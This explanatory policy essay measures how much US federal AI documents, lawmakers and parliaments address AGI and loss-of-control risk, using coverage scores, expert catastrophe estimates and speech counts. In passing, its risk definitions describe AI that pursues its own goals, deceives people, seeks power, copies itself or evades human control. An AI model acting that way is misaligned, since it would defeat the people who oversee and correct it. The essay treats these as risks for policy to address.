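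Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* reports that more than 50 advocacy groups have asked Democratic leaders not to let allies of the big technology companies chair the committees that will write AI rules. Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to chair the House Science Committee, counts AI among her priorities. A review by The Lever found that she had received tens of thousands of dollars from the technology investor Ron Conway and his wife. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* suggests that AI bills may be harder to pass than bills on quantum computing or fusion because AI has become so politicised.

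The new Congress will at least have a group of members whose main interest is AI safety. In November George Whitesides, Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen House members. They plan to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

Democrats' AI bills will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Owen Daniels of CSET told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March. As AP summarises it, the framework asks Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. A bill limited to those subjects would have a better chance of becoming law, but it would leave out AGI.

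## Measuring which risks AI laws and bills cover

Interviews can help explain why lawmakers leave AGI out of their bills, but they don't show how often this happens. Carvão and colleagues gave each bill a single main subject, so a hiring bill with a clause on runaway AI would probably count only as a hiring bill. Researchers at MIT and Georgetown's CSET instead score each document on each of 24 risks. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses those scores to study 684 federal documents. Only 38 mentioned AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, while 332 mentioned security vulnerabilities in AI systems.

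### How the scoring works

The documents come from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which CSET runs. It collects laws, bills, regulations, standards and similar texts that deal directly and substantively with AI. Most are American. It includes most of the federal AI laws and regulations enacted or proposed since 2020, most of the executive orders, and a selection of agency documents.

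The list of risks comes from MIT. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, explain that researchers collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 categories, from discrimination to environmental harm. None of the categories is AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. Three come close, according to the definitions in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*:

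- **AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values.** Such a system acts against what its designers or users want, and may deceive people, seek power or copy itself.
- **AI possessing dangerous capabilities.** These are skills that could cause mass harm, such as deception, hacking, weapons development and self-replication. The harm can come from a person misusing the AI or from the AI itself.
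- **Loss of human agency and autonomy.** People hand key decisions to AI until they have little control left, much as Helen Toner described to senators.

Recursive self-improvement has no category of its own, but the full definition of dangerous capabilities includes skill at AI development.

A language model scores each document from 1 to 3 on every risk. A document scores 1 if it does not mention the risk. It scores 2, "minimal coverage", if it discusses the risk in no more than a few sentences and describes no specific measures. It scores 3, "good coverage", if it sets out comprehensive measures with clear procedures, which usually takes at least a paragraph. To count as covering a risk, a document must discuss the risk itself. For example, a law that sets up an oversight board does not cover "governance failure" unless it describes how oversight might fail.

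A measure can score well on coverage without imposing a binding duty. A page of detailed instructions for a study of AI systems that resist correction could score 3 without requiring anything of developers. A one-sentence ban on releasing any such system would be about as strict as a law can be, but it might score only 2 because it is so short. Hung and colleagues also point out that a detailed measure may not work in practice.

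Before scoring the whole archive, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. They assessed cost, consistency, and how closely the models agreed with the reviewers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, so they used it for the rest, now more than 1,000 documents.

Six documents are too few to test the model on a rare risk. If 38 of 684 documents mention conflicting goals, 646 do not. The chance that six documents picked at random would all be silent on the subject is:

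(646 ÷ 684)^6 = 0.71, or 71%

Even if the researchers picked documents that covered more risks than usual, the model would have had very few chances to get this category right or wrong. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes its findings as indicative. It uses spot-checks to catch mistakes, and a systematic validation study is still under way.

### What the 684 documents cover

Hung and colleagues selected federal documents whose last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. They report two figures for each risk. Breadth is the share of all documents that mention it, and depth is the share of those documents that give it good coverage. For AI pursuing conflicting goals, 38 documents mention the risk and 10 of them cover it well:

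Breadth: 38 ÷ 684 = 0.056, or 5.6%

Depth: 10 ÷ 38 = 0.263, or 26.3%

The depth figure can make the coverage sound better than it is. Those 10 documents are only 1.5% of the 684.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16.3% |
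| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% |
| Loss of human agency | 64 | 9.4% | 16 | 25.0% |
| AI pursuing conflicting goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 | 5.3% |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 4.8% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |

The weapons row may be wrong because the paper's appendix swaps the descriptions of weapons and fraud. This is probably just a mistake in the table, but if the language model used the swapped descriptions, the correct figure for weapons would be the one listed for fraud, 160 documents.

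The counts for conflicting goals and dangerous capabilities add up to 161, but some documents may mention both risks. At least 523 of the 684 documents (76%) therefore mention neither.

Many more documents mention security vulnerabilities than conflicting goals, though many do so in only a sentence or two. The documents that mention conflicting goals are slightly more likely to propose something detailed, but this difference in depth is too small to mean much. If the model had misjudged three of the 10 documents with good coverage of conflicting goals, the depth for that risk would fall to 7 out of 38, or 18%.

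Lawmakers also neglected risks other than AGI. Environmental harm appears in as many documents as conflicting goals, and power centralisation appears in fewer. Only nine documents mention risks from groups of AI agents interacting, a subject that became much more pressing after the attack on Hugging Face. Hung and colleagues suggest that documents tend to give more coverage to risks that fit an established kind of regulation, such as privacy or computer security, and less to harms that are complex or indirect, or that nobody is clearly responsible for preventing. No established kind of regulation covered AI that pursues its own goals.

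### How experts rated the same risks

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to rate the same 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, except when choosing their top concerns. About 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and 125 in conflicting goals.

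For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Suppose one gave 5 points to negligible harm, 10 to minor, 35 to substantial, 30 to severe and 20 to catastrophic. The expected severity would be:

(0.05 × 1) + (0.10 × 2) + (0.35 × 3) + (0.30 × 4) + (0.20 × 5) = 3.5

That is close to the average of 3.49 for dangerous capabilities. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from this risk by 2030 at 21.5% if governments and companies carried on as before, and at 12% if they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. For conflicting goals, the chance was about 17%, or 9% with precautions.

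"Catastrophic" outcomes in the survey include more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and the worldwide collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, the research group that worked on the survey with the University of Queensland, told participants to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached. A cyberattack that killed nobody but cost $150 billion would therefore count, so the 21.5% is not an estimate of extinction risk. The survey's threshold is still far higher than the one in California's SB 53.

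The percentages also overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon falls under both the weapons and dangerous capabilities categories. The researchers warn against adding the percentages together, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

These experts may well be too pessimistic. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with good track records do. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that put the odds of a much worse catastrophe, with 800 million deaths, at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They describe their own results as broadly consistent with forecasting websites "within an order of magnitude", or a factor of ten. If their figure for dangerous capabilities were ten times too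 high, the chance of catastrophe in five years would still be about 2%.

The experts also disagreed with each other, most of all about how likely a catastrophe was. In written comments on conflicting goals, some doubted that AI has goals of its own, and one attributed any harm to human values that the model had absorbed. Another expected models to be able to carry out long engineering tasks alone by 2030, which would make sustained attacks on infrastructure possible. All of them answered before the test incidents of 2026.

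### Comparing the ratings with the coverage

The following table covers five risks, ordered by the experts' estimate of catastrophe without new precautions.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With pragmatic precautions | Share of federal documents that mention it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 18.0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% | 12% | 16.4% |
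| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 3.1% |
| AI pursuing conflicting goals | About 17% | 9% | 5.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 36.7% |

The percentages in the last column measure something different from the others, so it is more useful to compare ranks. A risk with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe does not need to appear in 20% of laws, and one good law might be enough. The experts rated dangerous capabilities, weapons and competitive dynamics equally, as the most severe risks, but dangerous capabilities rank only ninth of the 24 risks in breadth. Conflicting goals tie for 17th with two other risks. Security vulnerabilities rank first in breadth, though the experts did not rate them among the five most severe risks.

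The ranking is some evidence that federal documents paid too little attention to the dangers of AGI, but it also partly reflects how many kinds of bill each risk is relevant to. Almost any bill about government software can sensibly include a line on security. A clause about AI that seeks power belongs only in a bill about very advanced models, and there were few of those before 2026.

Documents often mention competitive dynamics but rarely discuss it in depth. MIT defines it as the danger that a race leads companies or countries to release unsafe AI. In many federal texts, the concern is instead that the United States will lose the race to China. The language model may have counted some of these texts as mentioning competitive dynamics, in which case the high figure partly reflects support for racing.

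### The paper's own score compares sectors

Hung and colleagues mainly compared sectors of the economy, such as finance, health care and national security. They compared the experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector was to each risk with how often documents about that risk also mentioned the sector. They did not design the study to test whether lawmakers had listened to warnings about AGI.

Take fraud and the finance sector. The experts gave finance a median rating of 5 out of 5 for vulnerability, which becomes 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the documents that mention fraud, 20% also mention finance. The divergence is the difference between the two:

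1 − 0.20 = 0.80

A second version of the score also accounts for depth. Hung and colleagues then combine each sector's results for all 24 risks, giving extra weight to large gaps. Finance and health care score worst on the combined measure of breadth and depth.

The score cannot show whether a risk as a whole gets enough attention. Imagine that only one of the 684 documents mentioned AI pursuing conflicting goals, and that it also mentioned finance. The sector's share would be 1 out of 1, or 100%. Even if experts gave finance the highest possible vulnerability, the divergence would be:

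1 − 1 = 0

The score would show no gap, even though 683 documents did not cover the risk. Breadth and depth are therefore the figures to use for AGI, although the paper features its sector rankings more prominently.

### What the counts leave out

The lack of a category for AGI could distort the results in either direction. S. 2604, the bill to prepare the Pentagon for AGI, uses the term throughout but treats AGI mostly as a military tool, so it might score 1 on conflicting goals. A bill about chatbots that encourage self-harm might score 2 or 3, because MIT's category includes any AI that acts against human values. The 38 documents are therefore not a list of federal texts on AGI, and someone would have to read them to find out how many deal with a system that escapes control.

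Hung and colleagues count proposals the same way as enacted laws, so their figures measure what officials and legislators wrote about more than what developers must do. They also give every document the same weight. A section of a flood-monitoring act that creates research fellowships at the National Weather Service and lists AI as a possible topic counts as much as a major executive order. There is no reason to expect that section to discuss AI that seeks power, but it lowers the breadth of that risk as much as any other document that doesn't mention it.

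That example also shows that AGORA can list a single section of a law as a separate document, so a large defence act with several AI provisions could appear several times. This may explain the gap between two counts of the AI-related laws that Congress has enacted. CSET has analysed 147 from January 2020 to March 2025, according to the notice of MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), while the Congressional Research Service counted fewer than 30 from 2017 to May 2025. The researchers could avoid some of these problems by calculating breadth only for documents about general-purpose or frontier models.

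AGORA also generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without being about it. California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under such laws, and federal laws on computer crime or financial fraud might cover some harms from AI. Hung and colleagues also exclude state laws, so SB 53 does not appear in their figures. Some national security documents are secret. The law may therefore protect people from a risk more than its low coverage in this study indicates, though general laws seldom require a developer to test whether a model evades control.

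Mistakes by the language model matter most for rare risks. Suppose it wrongly finds a risk in 2% of the documents that do not mention it. About 13 of the 38 results for conflicting goals would then be false, compared with about seven of the 332 for security vulnerabilities. The model could also miss documents, which would make the true number higher. Hung and colleagues do not include this uncertainty in their estimates.

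The data end on January 20, 2026, before Congress began writing bills on self-improving AI and superintelligence. Even if AGORA added them, breadth would barely change. Suppose it added 10 new bills, all with good coverage of conflicting goals, and nothing else:

Breadth: 48 ÷ 694 = 6.9%

Depth: 20 ÷ 48 = 41.7%

The number of documents with good coverage would double, but breadth would rise by only 1.3 percentage points. A sudden change in lawmakers' concerns shows up slowly in an archive that goes back to 2020, and the archive excludes what they say in speeches and hearings.

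### A smaller check by one person

A single person used a different method, scoring 21 prominent laws, declarations and company policies on 29 types of risk. Scores ran from 0 for no mention to 3 for measures with a way to enforce them. The average was 0.64, and only 2% of the 609 scores were 3s. Most of the documents therefore either ignored a given risk or mentioned it without doing much about it, and Hung and colleagues found something similar.

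The risks ranked very differently, however. Alignment and control had the highest average of the eight groups of risks, at 1.04, while conflicting goals came near the bottom in the federal documents. The choice of texts probably explains this. The 21 instruments were chosen partly for their relevance to frontier AI, and included the EU's AI Act and the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AGORA contains anything substantial about AI, including the weather fellowships.

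Only one person scored the 21 texts, so the scores depend on that person's judgement, and the sample is small. But the scores suggest that documents about the most advanced models discuss control, and that such documents are a small part of AI policy. Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control, and the EU's AI Act scored 1.3, although only the Act is binding.

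## Measuring how much politicians talk about AGI

Most members of Congress have never written an AI bill, but many have talked about AI in speeches, hearings and posts. In 2026 several people tried to record what every member thinks. One found that few members take AGI seriously, and that those who do come equally from both parties. Another found the parties far apart on AI. These findings can both be true, because whether a member wants to regulate AI need not depend on whether they believe in AGI.

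### Two databases of members' views

Zephaniah Roe published *What Washington Says About AGI* on January 16, 2026. Roe had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for public statements on AI by every member of Congress. GPT-4o, another language model, then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how worried they were about risks to humanity's existence, and how much they focused on competition with China. Roe compared these scores with ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress.

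Claude found no substantial statements by 151 members of Congress. Roe concluded that roughly 20 of the 535 members, about 4%, took AGI seriously, with no obvious link to ideology. The published list has 21 names: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent.

Some of the evidence is weak. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, is on the list for saying that AI will probably be one of the century's most consequential technologies, a view also held by people who doubt AGI. For Dan Crenshaw of Texas, Roe mentions only a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superintelligence. Roe checked the quotations in the article and found few errors in the wider data, but warned that the scores are noisy.

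Anusha Mathur, an editor at the news site NOTUS, built the other database and wrote about it in early June. Mathur classed members as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed, based on their statements and bills. A member who sponsored a bill to protect state AI laws would probably be classed as critical, and one who called for deregulation to advance AI would probably be classed as positive.

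Mathur found enough material to classify 256 members, slightly less than half of Congress. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. In each party, fewer than 15% held the opposite view.

Mathur emailed all the members to ask whether they agreed with their category, and these figures include their corrections. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. Asking members corrects mistakes, but it also lets them soften their record. Mathur moved about a dozen Democrats out of the critical group, many after anxious messages from their staff. Dave Min of California, for example, had warned at a roundtable that AI could lead to "a revolution". He then sent a statement that also praised its "tremendous innovation", and Mathur moved him to the mixed group. Without these changes, about 68% of the Democrats would have counted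 as critical.

### How both findings can be true

A member can fit Mathur's categories without having any view on AGI. A Democrat who worries about electricity bills or chatbots for children can count as critical, while a Republican who expects AGI soon can count as positive because he wants the United States to build it first.

Roe's own list shows the same division. Roe also noted whether each member on it was concerned about safety:

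| Concerned about safety? | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes, or mostly | 8 | 2 |
| Somewhat, or perhaps | 1 | 2 |
| No, or mainly concerned with the race against China | 1 | 6 |

Each party has the same number of members who take AGI seriously, but among them the Democrats mostly fear AGI itself and the Republicans mostly fear that China will get it first. Across Congress, Roe found that the members most worried about existential risk were mostly Democrats, and that the most conservative members were more likely to care only about China. The two databases' findings are therefore more alike than their headline results suggest.

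Both counts predate the attack on Hugging Face and are now out of date. *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026), published on November 19, covers the Congress that meets in January and grades members on what they have said about catastrophic risk. By this count, 42 senators and 120 House members take the risk seriously. Claude did the first grading. Amram then checked nearly every senator by hand, but has not checked the House as thoroughly.

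The rise from about 20 members to 162 probably exaggerates the change, because Roe looked for belief in AGI, whereas Amram might count a member who worried about AI-made bioweapons. But some of the increase must be real. In September, Hindustan Times reported that dozens of lawmakers were promoting new proposals to regulate AI models, after years of limited action.

### Counting speeches

No one seems to have published a count of "AGI" or "superintelligence" in the Congressional Record, the official transcript of debates in Congress. Several projects count mentions of AI in general, and their results depend heavily on their counting rules.

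The most careful study is about AI and work. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched them for words connected with AI and automation in many languages and found 19,411 matching speeches. They then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 that linked AI to work, and to record whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted done. The share of all speeches that matched the search rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026.

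Their findings resemble the American ones. Parties discussed AI and work about equally often but said very different things about it. Roughly nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view described AI as a threat, while the mainstream and radical right mostly described it as an opportunity. Speakers who saw a threat usually wanted regulation, and those who saw an opportunity usually wanted investment.

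Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* reports 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, or about 25 per country. Chueri and Törnberg's search, which covered fewer countries, found about 176 speeches per parliament per year. The countries and years differ, but much of this sevenfold gap probably comes from differences in the search words and in what counted as one mention.

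The results of such counts depend on the rules used. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, for its figures on Congress up to 2020, *The AI Index* counted an event only once even if several speakers mentioned artificial intelligence, and did not count the abbreviation "AI". Under those rules, a three-hour debate on superintelligence would count the same as a passing remark, and a speech that used only the abbreviation would not count at all. *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, by researchers at the University of Helsinki, describes this kind of work as a craft that involves many decisions about filters, samples and cut-offs.

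As with bills, a search for "AGI" would miss politicians who use other words. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat on Roe's list, expects to see "new species possessing intelligence which surpasses our own". According to Transformer, Raja Krishnamoorthi said at the June 2025 hearing on China that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people know it is safe.

Chueri and Törnberg's figures also exclude that hearing and every other committee session, because they cover only debates of the full chamber. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts the witnesses who spoke about AI at congressional hearings. There were five in 2017 and 102 in 2025, when 37% came from industry and 15% from universities. But the count does not separate witnesses who discussed AGI from those who discussed other AI topics.

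Chueri and Törnberg also leave out upper houses, which excludes some of the most direct parliamentary discussion of superintelligence anywhere. Britain's House of Lords took up the subject four times in under four weeks in early 2026:

- On January 8, Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a short debate on keeping advanced AI controllable, and cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that might evade human control (Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record, has the text).
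- On January 26, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked how the government planned to regulate superintelligent AI. The minister replied that people still debated its definition and whether anyone could achieve it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).
- On January 29, the peers held a longer debate, in which one of them thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support, as Parallel Parliament records.
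- On February 3, Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive. The reply in Parallel Parliament was that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030.

These four occasions don't measure how much the Lords talk about AGI, because nobody has counted the other subjects they discussed or compared the month with earlier ones. ControlAI's involvement also suggests that one determined group can raise a count considerably. In its replies, the government pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute.

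### What a measure of the gap would need

Researchers who compare warnings with policy should first settle on a list of risks, because the gap they find will otherwise depend on which examples they choose. The gap between warnings of extinction and laws on deepfakes is enormous, but it is much smaller between warnings about bioweapons and California's SB 53.

Researchers should then read company statements and bills in the same way, recording the risk each text covers separately from any action it proposes. Elon Musk's 2023 remark that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", which AP quotes, describes a risk but includes no proposal. Chueri and Törnberg already code risks and proposed actions separately in speeches, and their coding scheme could be adapted to AGI.

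Laws differ too much in force to simply be counted. Our World in Data warns in *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) that one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones. A binding duty should therefore weigh more than an order to conduct a study, and a mention of AGI should weigh little or nothing. Because no exact set of weights can be proven correct, researchers should publish the results under several.

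Proposals should also be weighted by their chance of passing. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has introduced a bill against superintelligence in the British Parliament. Bills introduced by a member rather than the government very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Giving Sobel's bill the same weight as a law in force would badly overstate British policy.

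Several bills with the same duty create another difficulty. Suppose ten bills would each require a shutdown switch, and each has a 3% chance of becoming law, about the recent rate in Congress. If their chances were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be:

1 − 0.97^10 = 0.26, or 26%

Their chances are not independent, because a single president could veto all ten. The true figure could be much closer to 3%.

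Every statement and text needs a date, because warnings can change much faster than laws. According to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, demanded a classified briefing on frontier AI when Congress returned on September 14, 2026. The article also reports that no bill was close to becoming law. A measure that subtracted laws from warnings would have shown the gap growing that week, though no law had become weaker. Researchers should publish the figures for warnings and laws as well as the difference.

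People must also check a language model's coding. Chueri and Törnberg compared their model with 728 human judgements. Its answer on whether a speech concerned AI and work matched the lead coder's in 97.8% of 538 cases. It matched another coder's for 85.8% of 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty. A study of AGI would need a similar set of hard cases, such as speeches that describe AGI without naming it.

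The hardest choice is how much attention would be enough. One benchmark could be the importance voters give to AI. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes a September poll in which AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues by importance, about level with crime, even though 64% of voters thought it likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. If a parliament divided its time equally among 39 issues, each would get 2.6% of the speeches. By that benchmark, the 1.70% that Chueri and Törnberg found for AI is low but not absurdly so. A benchmark based on experts' estimates of catastrophe would be far higher. Neither choice is neutral, so researchers should state theirs before they collect the data.

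### An invented country

Suppose the AI companies in a small country publish 100 statements in a year, and 60 of them warn about loss of control. The country has 200 AI laws and bills, and four of them mention it. By this count the gap looks very wide:

60% − 2% = 58 percentage points

Now suppose that experts had agreed in advance on five duties that would be enough: companies must test for loss of control, report incidents, keep a way to shut models down, admit outside auditors, and stop development if a test fails. One of the four texts is a law in force that binds every company able to build such a model, and it contains all of these duties except the duty to stop. Another is a bill with a 10% chance of adding that one. The other two texts only mention the danger. The expected number of duties is:

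4 + 0.1 = 4.1

That is 82% of the five, so the gap is only 18 percentage points. Including the other 196 texts, on subjects such as school software and faked images, made the first figure look bad, but those texts didn't leave anyone less protected.

Another country could have the reverse problem. If 120 of its 200 texts warned about loss of control but none required anything of developers, the gap would be zero when measured by the texts' wording but 100% when measured by the duties they impose.

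Even the count of duties depends on which duties the experts list. If the experts decided that only the duty to stop development mattered, the small country's gap would rise from 18% to 90% without any change in its laws.

### Is attention worth measuring?

Word counts measure attention, which is largely a poor guide to the quality of policy. Politicians can talk about extinction for years without passing anything, or pass a bad law after a week of frightening news. Silence doesn't prove neglect either, since a legislature that has passed a good law may have little left to discuss.

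Counting duties only partly answers the objection, because a duty may not work, and a strict rule could even do harm by driving research somewhere less careful. Judging a policy requires looking at how it changes what companies do, for example whether they catch dangerous behaviour earlier.

Counting speeches is still useful as an early sign. Members have to notice a danger before they write a bill about it, and a count can show when they do, months or years before any law. Speeches can also put a government's position on record, as the questions in the Lords did. But researchers have yet to test how well talk about AGI predicts laws on it. The American record so far gives reason for doubt, because the laws that bind frontier developers came from the states, although Congress heard from 102 witnesses on AI in 2025.
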